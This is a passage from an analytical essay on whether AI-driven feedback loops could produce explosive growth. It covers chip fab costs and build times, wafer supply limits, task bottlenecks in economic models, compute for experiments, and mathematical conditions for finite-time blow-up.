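Production with a new process increases slowly even in established fabs. TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. The process brought in 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

Some improvements avoid most of this delay. A new chip design for an existing process needs only wafers from a fab that is already running. In a call transcript from AllMind, TSMC also says it gets more wafers from its current fabs by managing them better. Manufacturers also start new fabs before earlier ones are finished. TSMC has nearly 25 projects under construction, so its capacity grows every year. But AI that depends on chips from a new fab can't help pay for another fab until those chips exist.

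Build times have not improved much in three decades. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, collected data on 635 new fabs from 1990 to 2020 and found an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the average rose from 610 days to 642 in Taiwan and from 665 to 918 in the United States. Transistor counts rose several thousand-fold over the same period, so better computers evidently did little to speed up construction. But a modern fab is much larger and more complex than one from 1990, so building it in about the same time is some progress.

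### Rock's law

Gordon Moore also described a law about the cost of chip factories, and he attributed it to Intel board member Arthur Rock. In the version that Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) gives, the cost of a factory doubles every four years, or grows 19% a year.

| Date | Cost of a leading fab |
|---|---|
| Around 1970 | $4 million |
| 1992 | about $0.5 billion |
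| 2017 | $7 billion |
| Mid-2020s | $15 billion (each of two Intel fabs in Arizona) to $25 billion (Samsung in Texas) |

The first and last rows come from SemiWiki. The 2017 figure is an industry estimate in The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* (2019), which also reports that costs had risen 11% a year over the previous 25 years. The 1992 figure follows from that rate. The rise from $4 million to $15 billion is about 16% a year, or 12% after inflation, so Rock's law is a little too steep. If it had held exactly since 1970, a leading fab would now cost more than $40 billion.

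A more expensive fab doesn't necessarily make more expensive chips, because it may produce more wafers, and each wafer carries more transistors. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) argues that the cost per transistor had kept falling for this reason.

Rising costs did reduce the number of companies that could afford to compete. Between 1996 and 2016, fab costs grew 13% a year while the chip market grew 5% a year, according to lecture slides from the Computer System Design Lab based on work by Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth. At those rates, the cost of one fab relative to the whole market more than quadrupled in twenty years. About 25 companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, but now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors in volume.

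AI demand has reversed this squeeze for now. TSMC expects its sales to grow 44% in 2026 and plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). That would buy about three fabs at $20 billion each. If fab costs rise 12% a year and a company invests a constant share of its sales, it can buy 29% more fabs each year when sales grow 44% a year, but 6% fewer when they grow 5%.

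TSMC could probably afford to build faster. In the third quarter of 2026 it invested 30% of its revenue, the bottom of its usual 30% to 50% range, and had a gross margin of 66%. It has good reasons to be cautious, since it would start selling chips from a fab ordered today in about 2029, and a fab without customers still loses value every year.

### What cost and delay do to the loop

In the four-sector model, the cost of fabs affects how much computing power a dollar buys. Suppose density grows 14% a year and research effort 6.8%, as in the last section. If the cost of a processed wafer stays constant, r_H is 2.1, and AI would have to take over 49% of chip research for the chip research loop to blow up by itself. If the cost rises 5% a year, computing power per dollar grows only 9%, r_H falls to 1.3 and the required share rises to 76%. If the cost rises 14% a year, r_H is zero and chip research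 adds nothing to the loop. Rising fab costs therefore lower the loop strength, but whether the total stays above 1 depends on how much computing power per wafer increases.

Construction time affects the speed of the loop and leaves its strength alone. If each round doubles computing capacity, rounds of four years give growth of 19% a year and rounds of two years give 41%. (A minimum time per round that never shrank would also exclude blow-up in the strict sense, though growth could still become very fast.)

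### More wafers or more computing power per wafer

Total computing power is the number of wafers multiplied by the computing power on each. For decades, nearly all the growth came from putting more computing power on each wafer.

SEMI, the trade association of chip manufacturers and their suppliers, reports that the area of silicon wafers shipped each year grew from 9,370 million square inches in 2010 (SEMI, 2021) to 12,973 million in 2025 (SEMI, 2026). That is an increase of 2.2% a year, and the 2025 figure was 8% below the one for 2021. Even if transistor density grew by only 14% a year throughout this period, it would account for about 86% of the growth in the number of transistors made. At the older rate of 35% a year, it would account for 94%.

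These totals include wafers for simple, cheap chips. Capacity for the advanced processes that AI uses, labelled 7 nanometres and below, is growing faster. SEMI (2025) forecast a rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, about 14% a year.

That is still far too slow to explain why the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If advanced capacity grows 14% a year and computing power per wafer grows by a third, about as fast as graphics processors used to improve per dollar, the two together give growth of roughly 50% a year. The remaining factor of 2.2 must come mainly from using wafers for AI chips that would otherwise have gone into phones and other products, though calculating with fewer bits per number also contributed.

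AI's share of advanced wafers can grow only until AI uses all of them. If that share started at a tenth and grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach the limit within three years. TSMC already gets 68% of its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips along with other processors, and only 21% from smartphones. Once AI can't take a larger share, its computing power can grow only as fast as fabs and chips improve. If computing power grew 50% a year and software efficiency kept tripling, AI labour would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of the recent tenfold. This slowdown is the most important thing the record of wafer capacity adds to the four-sector model's six-year simulation, which starts from the recent pace.

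Manufacturers are building more fabs, but capacity is growing more slowly than spending. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026), which covers fabs that use the largest standard wafers, forecasts that equipment spending will rise 31% in 2026, to $149 billion, and capacity 7%. For the next three years it expects spending to grow 12% to 18% a year and capacity about 8%. Part of the money pays for fabs that will open later, and part converts existing lines to newer processes, which raises computing power per wafer without adding wafers.

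The number of new fabs isn't rising either. Han (2026), in *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*, reports that companies are planning or building about 89 for 2026 to 2030, or 18 a year. In VerWey's data the average was 21 a year, although most of those fabs were smaller.

### What limits chip supply now

TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing was about $32 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the previous quarter. This covers only what TSMC charges for manufacturing, and the companies that design AI chips sell them for much more. With demand growing that fast, several inputs are scarce at once.

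The supply of lithography machines is one limit on how fast chipmaking capacity can grow. ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, and it shipped 44 of them in 2024 and 48 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. If it kept shipping 48 a year, they would add the same amount of capacity each year, so the percentage growth of capacity would fall. For capacity to keep growing 14% a year, ASML has to ship more machines each year, or each machine has to process more wafers. At the end of 2025 ASML had unfilled orders worth €38.8 billion, more than a year of sales, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. Supply rather than demand is also limiting 2026 sales of ASML's immersion machines, an older type, according to Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings*.

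AI processors also need fast memory, which sits beside the processor in the same package. SEMI (2026) expects memory makers to increase their equipment spending by 29% in 2026. Yet it expects memory capacity to grow only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027, partly because newer kinds of memory take more steps to make. Joining memory and processors requires advanced packaging, and TSMC says demand for its version, CoWoS, remains strong.

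Wei has said that wafer supply, not power for data centres, currently limits AI infrastructure. But he has also expressed concern about whether Taiwan's power supply can keep up with TSMC's expansion, according to New Kerala's *TSMC Accelerates Arizona Chip Production to 2027 Amid AI Boom*.

These shortages are typical when demand exceeds what an industry planned for several years earlier, and most should ease as new capacity opens. But they would return in every round of an accelerating loop, because each round would need more machines, memory and power than suppliers had planned for.

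### Would robots build fabs faster?

Forethought's chip production loop relies on robots that can build fabs and the machines inside them. Some evidence suggests that construction could be much faster. Fabs in Taiwan and the United States contain similar equipment, so physical limits can't explain why they take 20 and 38 months to build, respectively. Much of the work also consists of similar jobs that robots could do at the same time. The Exyte manager described fabs with 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections to pipes and cables. The production ramp might shorten too, because learning in chip factories comes largely from engineers looking for the causes of defects, and AI could do more of that work.

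Urgency has already saved some time. TSMC had at one point scheduled production at its second Arizona fab for 2028 and brought it forward to 2027 when American customers asked for more. (The plan in 2022 had been 2026.)

But faster construction shortens only part of the round. At the midpoints of Wei's ranges, a factory takes 30 months to build and 18 to ramp up, and another 15 months for permits brings the total to 63. If robots built five times as fast, the round would still take 39 months. If AI also halved the ramp-up time, it would take 30.

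Permits account for half of what is left. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a finding that they can take 12 to 18 months for larger American fabs. A fab may use five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes, so neighbours and regulators have legitimate concerns. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* lists projects by Micron, Amkor and SK hynix that environmental reviews or local protests have held up. AI could prepare the applications faster, but people would still decide on them. This limit also varies by country. Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* puts the average in Taiwan at 19 months for permits, design and construction together. A determined government could remove most of this delay.

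Tool production is harder to speed up. Exyte estimates that equipment accounts for over 80% of the cost of a fab, so robots that only put up buildings would affect less than a fifth of the cost. ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and any of them could delay a machine that needs its part. Many of those suppliers would need robots before ASML could ship several times as many machines. The suppliers would also need new factories, and the robots that build them would need chips from existing fabs.

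## Tasks and inputs that machines cannot replace

The parts of a lithography machine are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the rest. Tasks in research and production can also be complements, but the low thresholds in the four-sector model don't account for this because they come from setting the elasticity of substitution, θ, to 1.

### Effective labour when tasks are complements

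Suppose that research consists of many equally important tasks and that AI does a share f of them. Let X be AI labour and L human labour, both counted in human researchers. Each automated task then gets X/f, and each human task gets L/(1−f). The constant-elasticity formula combines them into effective labour, N:

N = [f (X/f)^((θ−1)/θ) + (1−f) (L/(1−f))^((θ−1)/θ)]^(θ/(θ−1))

If θ is ½, the inner exponent is −1 and the formula becomes

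N = 1 / (f²/X + (1−f)²/L).

With unlimited AI, the first term falls to zero, so N can't exceed L/(1−f)². This limit is 100 times L when AI does 90% of the tasks and 10,000 times L when it does 99%.

This gain is the product of two equal factors. The first comes from people concentrating on fewer tasks. When AI does 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. The second comes from AI finishing its own tasks instantly. Effective labour at θ = ½ works like average speed on a journey. If nine tenths of the route takes no time, the average speed is ten times the speed on the last tenth.

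AI is the scarce input at first. With f at 90%, effective labour is only 11 times L when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour. It rises to 55 times L with 100 times as much AI labour, and to 93 times L with 1,000 times as much. Adding more AI beyond that barely increases effective labour.

For any θ below 1, the ceiling is L/(1−f)^(1/(1−θ)). The table gives it as a multiple of L.

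| Share of tasks AI does | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

A ceiling on effective labour also limits research effort. Once effort gets close to that limit, the idea production function behaves as it does with a fixed research staff, and growth fades whenever β is above zero. So if automation stops below 100% and θ is below 1, no value of r produces a blow-up. The value of r only determines how far technology advances. A permanent 100-fold rise in research effort eventually makes technology 100^r times as good as it would have been, which is about 4 times if r is 0.32 and 100 times if r is 1.

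A θ of 0.3 and a θ just below 1 both rule out blow-up, but when θ is just below 1 the ceiling may be too high to matter in practice, so the size of θ is as important as whether it is below 1.

### How much bottlenecks slow research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same kind of formula to a laboratory with a fixed budget. The laboratory spends a third of its money on machines, materials and buildings and two thirds on people, roughly the split that official statistics report for research in rich countries. Machines already do half of its tasks, and θ is ½. Jones then asks how much faster the laboratory would make progress, at least initially, if AI improved in various ways.

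| Change | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times |
| The same, but AI can do only half of these tasks | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over all human tasks, but are no better than today's machines | 2.25 times |
| AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, and machines become infinitely good | 4 times |
| AI takes over 90% of human tasks, and machines become infinitely good | 225 times |

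The second row matters because much of the non-labour budget pays for things like microscopes, particle accelerators and electricity, which more intelligence doesn't replace.

To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, even if it were infinitely good at them. If it automated 60% of them, machines would need to become about 100 times as productive, and if it automated 80%, about ten times. Jones uses these results to assess a scenario from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a data centre holds millions of AI geniuses. If more than half of a field's human research tasks can't be done inside a computer, they would not speed that field up tenfold.

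Jones bases his estimate that θ is around ½ partly on a study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor in 2019, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a value of about ½ in the median field. The study estimated how the contributions of different people combine, so applying it to machines takes an extra assumption. Jones also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, hasn't greatly accelerated drug development as a whole.

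These examples are good evidence that θ is below 1, but little evidence of how far below. If a task accounts for 2% of research spending, Jones's formula implies that doing it infinitely well speeds up research by 4% at a θ of 0.5 and by 11% at a θ of 0.8. No one could use the history of economics to distinguish between those speedups. Yet at 90% automation, the ceiling on effective labour is 100 times L at a θ of 0.5 and 100,000 times L at a θ of 0.8.

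How much AI can speed up research probably varies by field. Jones expects that it could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because almost all of their tasks are cognitive, but that it would speed up drug development or particle physics much less. He adds that the economy has a second set of bottlenecks because it needs the output of many fields. If AI transforms some fields but not others, the slow ones will largely determine how fast the whole economy grows.

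### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure this for the whole economy. They call complementary tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits output, just as the weakest link limits a chain. Jones is Charles Jones, whose growth models appear throughout this subject.

They used official productivity data for American private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and for computers, motor vehicles, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and rate how automated each task was in each decade, because no statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

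Jones and Tonetti set θ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. They take this value from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of national income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is consistent with θ below 1, in which case an input that becomes very abundant should earn a smaller share.

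The data imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Most of the benefit to growth came from moving more and more tasks from people to machines. If machines had kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its subsequent productivity growth.

These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's ratings. If automation proceeded at half the rate those ratings indicate, the lower bound on the advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call this part of their work a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to check its consistency.

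They first use the model to estimate the effect of AI becoming infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, would raise output by less than 20%, or by 50% if θ were ½.

That last number is lower than the 125% gain that Benjamin Jones gets from the same θ and the same share of one third, because Jones and Tonetti keep everyone in their present tasks. The laboratory in Benjamin Jones's model instead spends the money it saves on the tasks that still limit its output. If the economy could likewise move all the resources in cognitive work to other tasks, the gain at a θ of 0.3 would be nearly 80%. The static figures therefore estimate the immediate effect better than the eventual one.

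In the full model, ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Research has an r of one third. Jones and Tonetti simulate one version in which AI continues the automation pattern of the private business sector as a whole, and another in which every industry starts to automate the way the computer industry did.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
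|---|---|---|
| Yearly advantage of machines over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Loop strength | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The explosion takes decades, even though the loop strength is twice the threshold, because the economy has to automate its weak links first. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes more generally that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

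The loop strength of 0.95 is very close to 1 and assumes a long-run capital share of 36%. With a share of 38% and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a value just above 1, and the actual share in 2023 was 42%. The slow case is therefore weak evidence that the economy is below the threshold, but better evidence that an economy near the threshold would change slowly.

The obvious objection is that both versions of Jones and Tonetti's model use rates of automation from before modern AI. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than even the fast version allows. Jones and Tonetti treat their two versions as extremes, but their historical data don't show that automation can go no faster than it did in the computer industry. The dispute is mostly about the speed of automation,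 which the model takes from history, and less about whether weak links exist.

### Automating fast enough

Davidson and colleagues reply to the bottleneck argument similarly. The ceiling on effective labour assumes that f is fixed, but if AI keeps taking over new tasks, the ceiling keeps rising. They find that it rises fast enough for the threshold without bottlenecks to still apply if the share of tasks left to people shrinks at least (1−θ) times as fast as the ratio of AI to human labour grows.

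The condition follows from the formula for N. The human term divided by the AI term equals

[((1−f)/f) × (X/L)^(1−θ)]^(1/θ).

This ratio stays bounded only if 1−f falls at least as fast as (X/L)^(1−θ) rises.

For instance, when θ is ½, the human share of tasks has to fall tenfold if AI labour rises 100-fold. If AI labour is 100 times human labour, L, and people do 10% of tasks, effective labour is 55 times L. If AI labour grows to 10,000 times L and the human share falls to 1%, effective labour is about 5,000 times L. Effective labour is roughly half of AI labour in both cases, so people never become the limiting input, and the sector behaves as if AI did everything.

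That pace is demanding. If AI labour grows tenfold a year, as it has recently, and θ is ½, the human share must fall by a factor of 3.2 each year, for example from 50% to 16%, then 5%, then 1.6%. If θ is 0.3, it must fall by a factor of 5 each year. By comparison, American business automated 1.7% of its remaining human tasks a year in Jones and Tonetti's data.

Slower automation still helps. If the human share of tasks shrinks at only a tenth of the required speed, the formula implies that effective labour eventually grows a tenth as fast as AI labour, as it would with a fixed automated share of 10% and a θ of 1. If AI labour grows tenfold a year and θ is ½, matching the 13% threshold for uniform automation would require people's share of tasks to shrink by about 14% a year in every sector. The historical rate of 1.7% a year would be equivalent to a fixed automated share of only about 1.5%.

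Near a blow-up, however, AI labour grows ever faster. Automation has to speed up with it, and the human share must approach zero by the blow-up date. This happens in Jones and Tonetti's fast version, because the feedback in their model speeds up automation as well as growth.

A single task that always requires people is therefore enough to end the explosive path eventually. If people always do 1% of research tasks and θ is ½, research effort can rise at most 10,000-fold. Technology could improve a great deal before research effort reached that limit, but its growth would then fade. In Jones and Tonetti's version for the whole economy, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year.

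The effect of a permanent human task depends on which sector it is in. Tasks such as running a kindergarten class or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night would limit economic output but not the pace of software research. A permanent human task within software research would limit that pace directly, even if AI were able to do the task. For example, a rule that people must approve every important change to an AI system would have this effect if approval took a fixed amount of human work.

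### Computing power for experiments

Even if AI replaced every human researcher, software research would still need computing power for experiments. If research labour and experiments are complements and the number of chips is fixed, experiments limit how fast research can proceed. Automating all human tasks would then not be enough to cause a software-only blow-up, whatever the value of r.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, tried to estimate θ for these two inputs. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They reasoned that if computing gets 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a developer that wants research as cheaply as possible should buy θ% more computing per researcher. A strong response means the inputs are substitutes.

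In the first specification, the inputs are researchers and raw computing power. The estimate of θ is 2.58, so extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. In the second, the inputs are researchers and experiments at the scale of the largest current models. The number of experiments is research computing power divided by the computing power used for training. Here the estimate of θ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

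The same history can support both answers. Suppose that computing gets ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a developer responds by buying 100 times as much of it per researcher. That is a very strong response when measured in raw computing power, with a θ of 2. But suppose that the largest models also need 100 times as much computing power to train. Each full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the developer still runs the same number per researcher. θ is therefore zero when measured in experiments, because the number per researcher hasn't responded to the price.

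Whitfill and Wu tentatively favour the second specification, and their caution is justified. They had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they estimated it as a fixed multiple of training computing power, using a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This fixes the number of full-scale experiments by assumption, which is a serious weakness because they are trying to measure how that number responds to prices. They also partly guessed wages and staff numbers, and their sample includes only four companies. Developers may also have bought chips instead of hiring because they couldn't train new staff quickly enough, which would make chips look like better substitutes for staff than they are.

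An experiment could estimate θ better. Benjamin Jones proposes giving researchers different amounts of each input and measuring what they achieve. In AI research, one could ask many teams to make the same model's training more efficient, and vary their labour, computing power and the size of the model separately. The labour could come from AI agents, which are easy to multiply. If ten times as much labour kept producing improvements with no extra computing power, θ would be high.

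Varying the size of the model that a team is trying to improve would distinguish the two specifications. In the first, a team with a given amount of labour and computing power progresses equally fast whatever the model's size. In the second, it progresses more slowly on larger models because it can run fewer full-scale experiments. Researchers would have to test each improvement at full size, since counting improvements that work only in small models would make labour look more useful than it is. They could start by treating a modest model as full size, but would then have to assume that the result also holds for the largest models.

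The second specification also counts against Forethought's reply that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. Developers also use these better algorithms to train larger models, so the number of full-scale experiments per chip doesn't change.

Data could be another bottleneck, because AI systems need good examples to learn from. Cunningham and colleagues note the counterargument that most progress in algorithms has let AI systems learn more from the same data.

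### Temporary growth spurts

Bottlenecks can also occur among the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of building a model than with others. They expect larger gains on work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than on work whose results take many, such as designing a new architecture. Progress could then accelerate for a while before slowing down.

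In their example, training needs two processes, and their computing costs add up. If the efficiencies of the two are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Suppose AI does all the research on the second process and no one improves the first. As the second gets cheaper, it accounts for a smaller share of the total cost, so further improvements to it matter less.

Suppose, for example, that the second process starts at 90% of the total cost, and that research on it has a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.2. Its r is then 3, far above the usual threshold, and overall progress accelerates at first. But the equations imply that the acceleration ends once the second process falls to a third of its original cost. By then the total cost has fallen by 60%, so overall efficiency is 2.5 times its starting level. After that, growth slows, and even unlimited progress on the second process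 can't raise overall efficiency above ten times its starting level.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches its limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can improve by at most a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve much more.

While it lasts, a spurt looks like the start of a blow-up. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that the present feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but even a later measurement above the threshold could reflect only a spurt. They suggest recording which types of algorithm AI improves most. The acceleration should be short if the gains are mainly in processes that already account for little of the total cost or are close to a limit. It could resume if later systems learn to improve the remaining algorithms.

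## How long each round of improvement takes, and where it must stop

The blow-up condition compares the gain from one round of a feedback loop with the gain from the next, but leaves out how long a round takes. In the equations so far, every gain takes effect immediately, so a loop can complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time. In practice, training a large AI model takes months and building a chip factory takes years.

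### Why shrinking intervals produce a blow-up

An early model of this kind comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Ord gives a simplified version. Suppose AI takes over the research behind Moore's law, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total is

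2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1.

Each round doubles computer speed but takes less time than the last. If every doubling took two years, growth would be exponential. If the intervals shrank as before but each round added only the same fixed amount of speed, computers would still pass every finite speed within four years.

The original model, from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), has two equations. In the first, a fixed yearly budget buys artificial researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, starting from one doubling every four years. With the middle of the three budgets Solomonoff tried, the number of researchers becomes infinite after about 11 years.

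Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. His equations give that size about six weeks before they reach infinity, when computing power per dollar is doubling every two weeks. If each new generation of chips took two years to develop, it would have to be about 10^15 times as good as the last to keep up that pace. So the equations would probably fail well before the community had grown 100-fold.

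The intervals don't have to halve each time. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the weakest link between knowledge and computer speed that would still give a blow-up. Suppose each new piece of knowledge takes the same amount of computation to find, and the first takes a year. If computing speed rises with the square of the number of pieces, the waiting times are

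1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = 1.64 years,

and knowledge becomes infinite. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, the times are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which has no limit. That sum grows very slowly, however. It takes 31 rounds to pass four years and more than 12,000 to pass ten.

Moravec was surprised that speed rising with the square of knowledge was enough to produce blow-up in finite time. In the notation used here, if speed rises with knowledge to the power p, then λ is 1 and β is 1/p, so r equals p. He had found the condition for blow-up, which is that r must be above 1.

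The computer scientist Hal Finney objected to this model in a 1999 message quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999). He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and ever more computers are hard to coordinate. The coordination objection amounts to saying that λ is below 1. If λ were 0.5, r in the squared version would fall from 2 to 1, and growth would be exponential instead of blowing up in finite time.

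### Faster than exponential, but finite at every date

Ord asks what happens when the growth equation doesn't contain a simple power of A. Let dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date of the blow-up:

T = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

A reaches infinity in finite time if the integral of 1/f(A), from A's starting value to infinity, is finite, and never reaches it otherwise. For f(A) = cA^(1+ε), the integral is 1/(εg₀), as in the first section.

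(Ord writes r for the exponent on A, so his r is 1 + λ − β and not λ/β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, but away from it they differ. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, r is 1.25 here and 1.1 in Ord's notation.)

Now take f(A) = kA ln A. The growth rate is k ln A, which rises without limit as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. But if u stands for ln A, the integral becomes

∫ du / (ku) = (1/k) ln u,

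which also rises without limit. A therefore never reaches infinity. Instead u grows exponentially, and A is the exponential of an exponential. This is the double-exponential growth that full automation of production gave when machines improved at a steady rate.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had come across nearly the same equation and found that squaring the logarithm restores the blow-up. So only a narrow range of equations gives super-exponential growth without a blow-up. Ord suggests that growth might fall in this range if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. He adds that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily push growth out of the range.

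The band matters more for measurement. When A rises from 1,000 to a million, ln A and A^0.1 both double. If the two equations start with equal growth rates, those rates never differ by more than about 6% over this range, even though only the power equation blows up. The difference becomes clear only at higher levels. Between a million and 10^12, the growth rate doubles again under the logarithm but quadruples under the power.

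Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless we already know the form of the equation. He still counts measured returns above the threshold as some evidence for a blow-up. A rising growth rate is not by itself a sign of blow-up. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but the measure would be finite on every date.

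### Rounds of fixed length

Ord points out that when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the volume rises in steps, though it seems to rise smoothly. Each increase has to travel through the air before the microphone can pick it up, which takes about a tenth of a second at a distance of 30 metres. AI development also moves in steps, but they are much longer.

Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round, also called its generation time, and Aₙ the level of technology after it. If every round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so the level of technology is still finite after ten years, and the same argument works for any other date. Finite-time blow-up is therefore impossible when rounds have a fixed length, however large the gains are. This is also true when the lengths vary, as long as every Tₙ is at least some fixed positive minimum.

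Suppose A starts at 1 and rises by A² in each one-year round. After each of the first five years, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3.3 million. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², blows up after exactly one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The time A takes to double falls towards zero in the stepwise version too, but each round still takes a year. Ord therefore argues that a shrinking doubling time isn't enough to identify a blow-up.

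If rounds can get shorter without limit, a blow-up becomes possible again. Ord's theorem is that A blows up if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and the gains in A add up to infinity.

If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, all the rounds finish by a finite date, and A passes every level before then. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so their total gain is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling even with infinitely many rounds.

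Ord uses two extreme cases to show that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. These times add up to infinity, so A never blows up. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite sum, but the gains add up to infinity, so A blows up.

But the theorem classifies the two cases by what happens at infinity, which would matter little to people living through the early rounds. If A starts at 1, the first path passes 10^600 in just over two years. The second takes about a century to blow up, and after 64 years A has risen by only 100.

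### How short rounds could become

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. In his examples, developing a successor to EUV lithography takes decades, finding a better way to pretrain a model takes months, and improving a scaffold (the software that lets a model plan and use tools) takes seconds. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will probably run out of improvements unless the model itself changes.

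Training is the main delay in the software loop. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) acknowledge that training a system from scratch takes months, but they suggest possible workarounds. Developers can train a finished model further instead of starting again. Better algorithms can also shorten the run, since doubling their efficiency lets the same chips train the same model in half the time. The length of a run is thus partly a choice, and developers have often used efficiency gains to train better models instead of finishing sooner. There is still a minimum, because each training step needs the result of the one before, however many chips are used.

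In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the software loop has the shortest delay, followed by chip technology and then chip production. The four-sector model ignores these delays, which is a problem because the slower loops are also the stronger ones, with r about 1.5 to 4 for chips but only about 1 for software. A new chip process now takes about three years, so a six-year path to a singularity would leave time for only two. Six years is therefore probably too short, unless software can contribute more than its r suggests.

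Would it help if rounds overlapped? A developer can start a new training run every week without waiting for the last one to finish, and improvements then arrive almost continuously. Ord covers this case with a delayed equation,

dA/dt = f(A(t − T)),

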